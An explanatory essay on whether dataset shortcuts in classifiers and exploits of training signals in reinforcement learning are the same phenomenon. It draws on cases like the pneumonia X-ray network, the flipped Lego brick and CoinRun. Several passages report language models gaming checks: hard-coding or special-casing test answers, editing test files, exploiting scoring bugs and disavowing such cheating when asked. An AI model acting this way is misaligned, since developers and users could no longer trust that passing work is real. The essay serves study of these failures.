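# Are dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal the same phenomenon?

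## What is a dataset shortcut, and what is an exploit of a training signal?

A dataset shortcut is a rule that a machine-learning system learns from its training data and that gives right answers there for the wrong reason. For example, a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the scan. An exploit of a training signal is behaviour that earns a high score in training but fails at the task the developers intended. In one case, a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack one Lego brick on another collected reward by turning a brick upside down.

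In both cases, the developers had a target, meaning what they wanted the system to get right or bring about. One target was a correct diagnosis and the other was a stacked brick. Both systems scored well but missed their targets. However, they had gone through different kinds of training.

### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, developers train a network on examples paired with the right answers, called labels. A chest X-ray, for example, might be labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network predicts a label for each image, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers (about seven million of them in the pneumonia network) to lower the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

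Reinforcement learning trains a system without a list of right answers. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulation, and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because the agent learns by trial and error, it has to happen to try a rewarding action before training can make that action more frequent.

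A training signal is the information, such as labels, losses or rewards, that training uses to update a system. An evaluator is whatever produces that signal or the score people later use to judge the system. It can be a file of labels, a program, a suite of software tests, a person or another model.

### Dataset shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by sorting decision rules, which assign an answer to every input, according to how widely they succeed. The paper's example is a small network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use many rules, which fall into four groups.

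| Decision rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures that break the old pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by the position of the object |
| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works | Go by the shape of the object |

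The network learned to classify the pictures by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons elsewhere, its performance fell to random guessing. Shape and position gave the same answer in every training picture, so nothing in the training data favoured shape over position. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters all over the image.

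Position in these pictures is a cue, meaning a feature that correlates with the target in training but is not the target. More exactly, a dataset shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a cue, scores well on data like the training data, and fails when the cue no longer correlates with the target.

The usual way of testing a classifier cannot reveal such a rule. Developers normally split one body of data at random, then train on one part and test on the other. This guards against memorisation, because the test pictures are new to the network. But the test data still has the same regularities as the training data, including the link between the cue and the target. If the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on one input in a thousand from this source, their accuracies can differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a bigger test set will only make the measurement of that difference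 more precise. If they never disagree, no test set from this source can distinguish them.

Telling them apart requires out-of-distribution data, meaning data from a different source or process than the training data, and it must differ in the feature the shortcut uses. In the original set, moons are smaller than stars, so a network can classify them by counting white pixels. Pictures with stars and moons of random size would expose that network, but not one that relies on position.

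The pneumonia classifier shows the same structure in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, so the hospital was a strong cue for the label.

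The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the two training institutions combined, and 0.815 on scans from a third source, in Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined test set. When the network was tested on one training institution at a time, so that knowing the hospital could not help separate patients with pneumonia from those without it, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

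Chest X-rays can contain clues to the hospital where they were taken. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, which looked different from site to site. To measure how well such clues identify the hospital, Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia classifier, to name it. The network was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH scans, and it did not need the token, since most regions of an image were enough on their own. This does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used these clues, but retellings of the case tend to merge the two networks and credit the classifier with the near-perfect result.

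Better evidence for that comes from an experiment in which the researchers varied the strength of the cue. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided. When the rates were equal, a network trained on the group scored 0.739 on new scans from the same institutions and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger cue raised the score on scans from the same institutions and apparently lowered it on those from Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise at the original institutions is well outside the margin of error.

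The problem recurred during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes COVID-19 classifiers that lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Testing on X-rays from a new hospital does not always expose a shortcut, however. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube, the standard treatment, when they are X-rayed. A network that detects the tube could do well in any hospital that treats such patients and still miss untreated patients in the emergency room, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

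### Exploits of a training signal

The Lego agent comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). Its simulated arm had seven and a half seconds to pick up a brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for steps along the way, such as reaching the brick and lifting it.

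One version of the lifting reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). Picking up the brick raises that face, but turning the brick over on the table does too and is much easier, and the agent learned to turn it over. At another stage of the work, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the reward for holding.

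The proxy reward is the reward that the program computes. The true reward would measure the target perfectly, but in most projects nobody can write it down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking: optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if a change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. The lifting reward is hackable, because an agent that switches from occasional clumsy stacking to reliable flipping gets more proxy reward and less true reward.

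OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the same thing in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that the agent's developers had not designed. Human players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The developers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

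The scoring rule was only part of the problem there. Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or if there had been no lagoon. In other cases the reward is reasonable and the flaw is in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible because of an error in the simulated physics.

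An exploit is behaviour that the evaluator scores highly even though it fails the target in that same case. The brick is lying unstacked on the table when the reward arrives, and anyone watching the training run can see it. The position rule for stars and moons, by contrast, gives the correct answer on every training picture and fails only when the pictures change.

A related failure, goal misgeneralization, occurs when an agent trained on correct feedback competently pursues a different goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with several examples. In one, a video-game agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

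### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Most researchers who write about exploits call them reward hacking, but the phrase now has a second meaning. Skalse and colleagues use it for a relation between a policy and the reward function that trained it, so nobody can diagnose it from behaviour without knowing what the training rewarded.

The newer use of "reward hacking" concerns large language models, which developers first train on text and then often train further by reinforcement learning. People give such a model a task in a written prompt, and often mention how they will check the result. A model that cheats on the check is also said to be reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the term for models that exploited bugs in the scoring code of METR's evaluations instead of solving the problems, although the same models disavowed such strategies when asked.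 MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) applies it to agents that hard-code the answers to the automated tests of their work. A better name for this is task gaming, which means cheating on a task and a success measure that the model learns about from its prompt, whatever training caused the habit. A model normally receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, so task gaming there is at most indirect evidence about the reward in training.

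Exploits of a training signal and task gaming often occur together, though either can occur without the other. A model that hard-codes answers to pass software tests in training, and is rewarded for passing, is doing both. Training does seem to contribute to task gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of such cheating by between 32% and 170%. The increase alone does not establish that the training had rewarded cheating.

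A model can exploit a training signal without gaming a task. After the launch of GPT-5.1, for example, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The developers had wanted playful language and had unknowingly rewarded mentions of creatures. The model was not cheating, since no user had set a task with a check that it could pass just by mentioning goblins.

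Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced task gaming without a faulty reward. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making a special exception for the wrong one. Extra instructions urged the model to pass the tests, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers discarded those answers and trained the model only on honest solutions, with the extra instructions removed from the prompt. On new problems of the same type, the retrained model cheated more than it had before.

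No label in that procedure favoured cheating. The model probably learned to cheat from the reasoning it had written out before each answer. It mentioned the test cases in half of these texts and stated an intention to pass them in about a third, so training on the honest answers also trained it to think along those lines. Azarbal and her colleagues do not believe that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat, and the same training reduced the rate of cheating in two models that already cheated a great deal. The result still shows that task gaming can arise without a reward that favours it.

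Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning, but calling dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal "the same phenomenon" can mean that one definition covers both, that one cause produces both, or that evidence about one is evidence about the other. A broad enough definition could cover both the hospital token and the upturned brick even if they had different causes and a remedy for one did nothing for the other.

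## Why are the two often called the same thing?

With both dataset shortcuts and exploits of a training signal, a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Two papers, one on each topic, use nearly the same example, a student who gets good marks without learning the material. Geirhos and colleagues, writing about dataset shortcuts, imagine Bob, who memorises a history chapter and does better on a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who tries to understand the subject. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020 about exploits, imagine a student who copies someone else's homework. They also write that an agent can find a "shortcut" to reward without completing its task.

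### Who makes the claim

Geirhos and colleagues go furthest, arguing that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of a single problem, shortcut learning. They compare this to how Newton's law of gravitation explained both the tides and falling objects. They also find the problem in animals. Rats once seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. Researchers later discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

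"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" says that reward functions in reinforcement learning often contain unexpected shortcuts that make reward hacking possible. Its example is a program that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. The paper does not check this example against its own definition, which requires a shortcut to fail on a different kind of data. Pausing does depend on particular conditions, since it would stop working if somebody removed the pause button. But even under the original conditions, it is clear that the program is not playing Tetris.

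The same passage mentions a problem in robotics that fits the definition better. Robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulation. Varying the simulated colours, sizes and lighting helps a lot.

Lilian Weng's 2024 survey, *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, calls shortcut learning in classification "closely related to reward hacking", which is a weaker claim than saying they are the same. Deng and Yang (2024) quote that sentence at the start of a post that aims to develop the connection.

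The two vocabularies overlap most in research on reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences and whose scores serve as the reward for another model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, start from the fact that reward models often give higher scores for features unrelated to quality, such as answer length. They call these features shortcuts, and they call it reward hacking when a language model learns to exploit them.

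Up to that point, the two terms describe events in two different networks. But Yang and colleagues also describe the standard reward model design as vulnerable to reward hacking, and they count making a reward model less sensitive to length as progress against reward hacking. They are then using "reward hacking" for a flaw that the reward model would have even if nobody trained a language model with it.

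*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) discusses needlessly long answers under the heading of "stylistic shortcut learning" and treats them as a form of reward hacking. It also lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related" terms for reward hacking, although goal misgeneralization originally referred to failures that occur despite correct feedback. This usage is weak evidence that the phenomena are the same, because people who build reward models usually face both problems together and may have little reason to separate them.

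### Classifiers on a list of exploits

Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The list includes exploits by reinforcement learning agents and by evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions through mutation and selection. Anyone can submit an example through an online form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits the definition or is merely surprising.

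The early version of the list included several classifiers. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) mentions one that had learned that skin lesions photographed with a ruler were more likely to be cancerous. Another entry described networks trained to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms. The two kinds were shown in alternating order, so the networks learned the order and nothing about the pictures. Healthcare Economist reproduces a third entry, about a pneumonia detector that identified which X-ray machine had taken the picture.

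Later copies of the list have fewer classifiers. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy that links to a separate list for goal misgeneralization, still has the mushrooms but not the ruler or the X-ray machine. In a copy with entries from 2023, confusingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the mushrooms are gone too. Other people made these copies and may have dropped entries by accident. Still, the pattern suggests the list's criteria for an exploit became narrower once goal misgeneralization had its own list.

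One image classifier appears in both copies. An evolutionary algorithm had to sort images, and it inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive. The evidence is thin, since the source is a 2013 comment on the web forum Hacker News, but the entry's wording shows how the intended and misspecified goals differ. The later copy gives the intended goal as "Classify images by content" and the misspecified goal as "Classify images correctly".

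The same wording would put the ruler case back on the list of exploits. The developers intended the network to judge lesions by their appearance, but specified only that it judge them correctly. Any dataset shortcut becomes an exploit if the specification is to get the right answers and the intention is to get them from the right features. Likewise, Bob's exam answers are right, and so is the other student's copied homework. Both students fail only because the teacher wanted them to learn something. Whether a failure counts as an exploit therefore depends partly on how much detail people use to describe the target.

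The two subjects also share many anecdotes. Several entries on Krakovna's list come from a web page by Gwern Branwen about the tank legend. In this old and probably untrue story, a network seemed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned to detect the weather. Geirhos and colleagues list the same legend among the earlier labels for shortcut learning. Another entry, about an agent that nudged a virtual pinball table to trigger a high-scoring switch over and over, comes from a 2019 paper on "Clever Hans predictors". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand language but was reading its questioners' faces, and researchers often use its name for dataset shortcuts.

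### The formal argument

There is also an exact argument for treating the two together. Any classification task can be rewritten as a very simple reinforcement learning task.

Take a set of pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. In each episode, the environment draws one picture at random and shows it to the agent. The agent takes a single action, which is to name a label. Its policy π determines the label, so the answer is π(*x*). The reward is 1 if π(*x*) = *y* and 0 otherwise, and then the episode ends. The expected reward is

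*J*(π) = 1 × P(π(*x*) = *y*) + 0 × P(π(*x*) ≠ *y*) = P(π(*x*) = *y*).

The last expression is the probability of a correct answer, which is the classifier's accuracy. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the most accurate classifier. In the stars and moons example, the position rule and the shape rule both earn a reward of 1 in every training episode.

The rewriting does not work in the other direction. In CoastRunners, what the boat met next depended on where it had just steered, and a fixed file of labelled examples cannot represent that dependence. The one-step task can be rewritten because the agent's answer has no effect on which picture comes next. The learning process still differs, even when the best solution is the same. A supervised network receives the correct label for every picture, whereas the agent finds out only whether its own guess was right.

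The argument also does not establish what kind of reinforcement learning failure a dataset shortcut is. In the rewritten task, only correct answers were rewarded, so the position rule looks more like the video-game agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin than the robot arm that turned over a brick. Langosco and colleagues draw the same comparison, writing that goal misgeneralization can resemble the use of unreliable features in supervised learning and calling both "competent misgeneralization". They add that in supervised learning it is hard to tell whether a system has lost an ability or is applying it to the wrong goal.

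The idea of a proxy also supports treating the two as the same. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from a research center at Georgetown University, notes that an image classifier's training objective is to misclassify as few training images as possible. This objective is a proxy for the developers' goal of classifying any image correctly. A classifier can therefore have a proxy reward (accuracy on pictures like the training pictures) and a true reward (accuracy on all the pictures that matter).

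With these two rewards, a dataset shortcut can meet the definition of reward hacking that Skalse and colleagues proposed. Suppose half of the pictures that matter have the old layout of stars and moons. One network classifies by shape and gets 95% right, whether or not they have the old layout. Another classifies by position and gets 100% of the pictures with the old layout right, but only 50% of the rest. Switching from the first network to the second raises the proxy reward from 0.95 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

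This technically fits the definition of reward hacking, though it is an unusual case. The proxy leaves out half of the pictures but never rewards a wrong answer. By contrast, the robot arm's lifting reward covered the upturned brick and rewarded it.

The research behind *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), an article for a wider public, gives a more general description. It treats training as a search for a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, such as a classifier that turns images into labels or an agent that turns observations into actions. A score *s*(*f*, *D*) measures how well the function does on the training data *D*. When two functions both score well on *D* but behave differently elsewhere, the score doesn't determine which one the system learns, so something else must, such as a tendency of networks to learn simple rules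 first.

The stars and moons fit this description exactly. The Lego brick fits it less well, because lifting and flipping already look different in the training episodes. The formula has no term for whether a high score was deserved.

The two functions can also score differently. The boat outscored human players by going in circles, so the training signal favoured circling over racing. Dataset shortcuts can have the same advantage, as Zech and colleagues found when they strengthened the hospital cue available to their pneumonia networks.

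The researchers who describe the failures this way do not conclude that they are the same. Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook*, a set of exercises from Google DeepMind, sorts failures by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system competently pursued a goal. In specification gaming, the data was incorrect and the system competently pursued a goal. In goal misgeneralization, the system also competently pursued a goal, but the data was correct. If the data was correct and the system did not competently pursue a goal, they call the failure capability misgeneralization.

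Some cases are hard to classify. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* includes an exercise about InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed instructions when a user asked how to break into a neighbour's house. According to the post, the model misgeneralized if the people who labelled the training answers would have preferred a polite refusal. Otherwise, the fault was in the specification. The post predicts that such questions will become harder to answer as systems become more complicated. But a case that is hard to diagnose can still have only one of the two faults. Developers would have to look for misgeneralization in what the model learned, and for a faulty specification in what the labellers rewarded.

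### Does an exploit count as a shortcut?

One way to unite the two is to treat dataset shortcuts as a kind of reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues do the reverse and count reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning. We can test that classification against a stricter definition of a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) describes a dataset as a collection of features, from single pixels to the colour of a bird's wing. A task is to infer target features from input features, and only some of the inputs are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between an irrelevant input and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

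Their main example is a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds by detecting water in the background. The correlation between waterbirds and water exists in nature, but other correlations come from the way people collect data, for instance if only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the developers want. If they wanted the network to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would not.

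Under this definition, a shortcut does not have to fail. Steinmann and colleagues criticise an earlier definition for excluding perfect correlations, because a feature can match the target in every case and still be the wrong basis for a decision. But Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut only if it fails on other data.

The Lego agent does not easily meet the stricter definition. If the target feature is a stacked brick, the agent would have to be relying on some input that has nothing to do with stacking. But to turn the brick over, as it wrongly did, it needs to know where the arm and the brick are, and it would need the same information to stack the brick. If the target feature is instead the reward, its correlation with the height of the brick's bottom face is not spurious, because that height determines the reward.

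The reward function itself is much closer to a dataset shortcut. It used height as a sign of lifting, which fails when the brick is upside down. It differs only in that a person wrote the rule, whereas a network learns a dataset shortcut. When the evaluator is a reward model, a network does learn the rule, which helps to explain why people working on reward models use the two terms interchangeably. In both cases the evaluator relies on the shortcut and the agent exploits it.

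### Same definition, same cause or shared evidence

The easiest claim to defend is that one definition covers both. The definition "scores well without doing what the developers wanted" fits the ruler, the brick and the paused game of Tetris. The formal argument supports a definition this broad but does not establish the cause.

A claim that the two failures share a cause has to identify something in training that produces both. Wang and colleagues propose a cause for reward hacking in their Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Developers care about many things, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but training reduces them to a simple score. Very different behaviours can then receive the same score, as when a flawed checker accepts both a valid proof and a fabricated one. Training pushes the model towards whichever behaviour earns the score most easily. As the model and its evaluator adapt to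 each other, the evaluator's blind spots can become permanent.

The first part of this hypothesis extends easily to dataset shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues give a similar explanation for the bird classifier, which receives only pictures and labels, with no description of what makes a bird a waterbird. The task therefore does not rule out using the background. The rest of the hypothesis is harder to extend, because a classifier with a fixed training set does not produce new pictures that might expose labelling errors, and the labels do not change in response to what it learns. The two failures could therefore share one cause and differ in others. An experiment could test this by changing one feature of training, such as network size, and checking whether both failures become more or less common.

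The claim about evidence matters most in practice because it determines whether a result about classifiers should change what we expect of agents. The shared definition alone supports a weak version of the claim, that a high score does not prove a system has the ability the test was meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues recommend assuming a shortcut whenever one would explain the score, and that advice applies equally to agents.

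A stronger version of the claim is that findings about which systems fail, and which remedies work, carry over from one failure to the other. Yang and colleagues have evidence for this in a special case. They designed a reward model to ignore irrelevant features such as length, and language models trained with it on mathematics and dialogue performed better than those trained with other reward models. Reducing a shortcut in the reward model improved the language models' behaviour because the reward model supplied their reward. A chest X-ray classifier and a robot arm have no such connection, so a remedy that works for the classifier would have to be tested separately on the arm.

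## Who is fooled, and by what?

A dataset shortcut can arise even if every label in the training data is correct. An exploit requires the evaluator to make a mistake, because it is by definition a failure that receives a high score. This difference is the clearest reason for treating the two as separate phenomena.

### The learner, the evaluator and the developers

In the stars and moons example, the evaluator was a file of correct labels, but they didn't determine which rule the developers had in mind. The robot arm's evaluator was a formula that rewarded the upturned brick as if the arm had lifted it. Whether an agent has any model of the evaluator's mistake is a separate issue.

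People can reward the wrong behavior, just as the formula can. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an agent trained on human ratings to grab a ball with a claw. It instead learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the raters rewarded it. A second camera at another angle would have shown them their mistake.

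The evaluator's mistake can come from outside the reward formula. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but they call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. When faulty physics let the walking robot slide along, it got a high score without walking, as it could have with a bad formula.

Developers can misread the score in both cases, but they make different mistakes. With a dataset shortcut, the score is accurate because the network did classify the pictures correctly, but the developers wrongly conclude that it can recognise shapes. Geirhos and colleagues trace this mistake to a tacit assumption that a system which performs like a human must work like one. Researchers built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to measure object recognition, but networks seem to do well on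 it mainly by recognising textures. A standard network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. With an exploit, the score is already wrong before the developers draw any conclusion from it.

### Marking the training cases again

Suppose a perfect judge, who knows exactly what the developers want, regrades every answer or action from training. If the judge fails some that the evaluator passed, the evaluator was wrong. If not, the evaluator gave no undeserved credit, and any hidden problem will appear only in cases outside training.

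Two examples with invented numbers show how this works. In the first, a classifier checks 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia, which half the patients have. All the labels are correct. The classifier relies entirely on a hospital marker that matches the label in 950 cases, so it scores 95%. The perfect judge also counts 950 correct answers. At a new hospital, where every scan has the same marker and half the patients have pneumonia, the classifier gives the same answer for every scan and is right 50% of the time.

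The second system is a coding agent that attempts 1,000 programming tasks and passes the tests on 950. In 300 of those 950, its program checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem, which is known as special-casing. The other 650 programs are sound. The agent also scores 95%, but the perfect judge accepts only 65% of its work.

| Invented system | Evaluator's score in training | Perfect judge's score on the same cases | Results elsewhere |
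|---|---|---|---|
| Scan classifier | 95% | 95% | 50% right where the marker carries no information |
| Coding agent | 95% | 65% | About 65% right on similar tasks, while similar tests still report 95% |

The relevant measure is the share of training cases that the evaluator passes and the perfect judge fails, which is zero for the classifier and 30% for the agent. Subtracting the judge's score from the evaluator's can understate this share, because bad tests may also reject good programs. If the 50 programs that failed the tests had been correct, the agent would have been right in 70% of tasks and the two scores would have differed by only 25 points, although the agent would still have special-cased 300 tasks.

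Using the perfect judge in training would not help the classifier, because the judge would assign the same 1,000 labels and the marker would still predict them. The coding agent, however, would lose 300 of its rewards. Testing on new data exposes the classifier's reliance on the marker when the marker is no longer informative, but it can miss the agent's cheating if the new tasks come with tests that are just as easy to exploit.

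Researchers already measure exploits in roughly this way. In one experiment in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), language models are asked to solve arithmetic puzzles but can also earn the reward by editing the file that tests their answers. The paper defines reward hacking as the gap between the reward used in training and a second reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model answered questions about charts but earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold during training, while its accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

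No real judge is perfect, and a better judge may also have a different target. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

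A change can repair a fault and still fall short of a project's standards, so this result does not mean that half of the contributions were exploits. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after feedback. The number of failures depends on whether success means a working repair or code that the project would accept. The tests served as a benchmark here, so the result does not show what any agent's training rewarded.

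The perfect judge would approve some behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests for two kinds of loophole. When the loophole is in the program that checks the answers, the researchers check the answers again with a program that lacks it. When the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, they supply a wrong hint and see whether the model now fails. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Marking its original answers again would not have exposed the copying, because the hint, like the hospital marker, had led the model to the right answers.

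### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The perfect judge would also pass the video-game agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When they tested the agents with the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently.

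The researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall, which had always been next to the coin, by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and ran through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right. The agent's critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy, had learned something else. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

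In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same result. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably been collecting coins by accident. The agents in the original experiment missed the coin less often than agents that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

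The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout training. The agent earned 10 points if it reached the coin and none if it did not, and a perfect judge would have awarded the same points. The problem was the choice of levels, and Langosco and colleagues confirmed this in another experiment. When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test, and more random levels helped further. The reward stayed the same, but in the random levels, running to the right and collecting the coin could earn different rewards. More variety of this kind would not have corrected the Lego agent, because turning over any brick raises its bottom face.

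The remedy works only if the reward is also correct in the added levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explicitly assumes this and notes that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes the same assumption. It also warns that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If they are, training on these cases could replace a shortcut with an exploit.

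In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school-level mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A the correct answer. Models trained on these questions with reinforcement learning could earn full reward either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled, where always choosing A would be right about a quarter of the time.

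After the biased training, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B got 31% of these questions right and chose A 94% of the time. Without that training, it got 82% right and chose A 26% of the time. Some models resisted, including the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 family. Despite the paper's title, Mishra and colleagues classify the failure as goal misgeneralization and explain that language-model researchers call the wider family reward hacking. The experiment rewarded only correct answers, so the failure is not an exploit by the test of marking the cases again.

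These experiments suggest that goal misgeneralization is the closest counterpart among agents to a dataset shortcut. In both, the feedback is correct but fits more than one rule, and the failure appears when those rules give different results. Langosco and colleagues only note a resemblance to unreliable features in supervised learning, but Shah and colleagues list several classifiers as examples of goal misgeneralization. For the pneumonia network, they give the intended goal as "detect pneumonia" and the misgeneralized goal as "detect hospital". Yang and colleagues treat "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" as names for the same behaviour.

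The match is not exact, because the definition of goal misgeneralization that Shah and colleagues propose requires the system to still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. This means that developers could quickly adjust it to do the task well. The system does not need an internal representation of a goal or a desire to pursue one. The only capability Shah and colleagues list for the classifiers is detecting features of images. It is unclear whether a small adjustment would make the pneumonia network good at finding pneumonia or whether the network would have to learn this almost from scratch. In the second case, it would have a dataset shortcut but would not meet the definition of goal misgeneralization.

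Competence can also make the failure worse. In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its past rewards, which were now negative. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

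### Outer and inner misalignment

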